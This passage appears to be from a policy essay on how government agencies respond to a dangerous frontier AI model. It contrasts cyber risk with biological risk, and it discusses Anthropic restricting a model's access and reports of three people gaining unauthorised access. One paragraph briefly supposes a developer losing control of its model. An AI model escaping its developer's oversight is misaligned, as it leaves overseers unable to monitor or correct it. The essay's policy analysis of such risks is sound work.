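Existing agencies are unusually well suited to handling cyber risk. Software makers can issue repairs, banks employ security teams, and bodies such as CISA and the NCSC know whom to contact. If a model made it easier to create a pathogen, warning hospitals would help, but they could not protect their patients by installing an update. Health agencies and biologists would have to lead, and few of them test frontier models now. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the Food and Drug Administration appears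 to lack the authority to appoint experts and consultants, so it could not bring in company researchers that way.

If a developer lost control of its model, bank supervisors and telecoms regulators would have even less to do at first. The developer might be the only organisation able to see what the model was doing, so access to the developer and legal power over it would matter more than contacts in other industries.

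Governments also had some time to respond and a cooperative developer, Anthropic, which announced the danger itself and restricted who could use the model. If a developer published its model's weights, governments could not recall the copies through negotiation or a letter like Lutnick's. Even under Anthropic's restrictions, three people may have gained unauthorised access, according to press reports cited by Cal OES.

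A hurried response can still be good enough. Banks had a warning on the first day, and specialists in both countries tested the model. Frazier notes that some cyber security experts considered the alarm premature. If they were right, CISA's two-month wait may have done little harm, but if criminals had obtained the model in April, the wait could have left power companies and hospitals without good advice when they most needed it.
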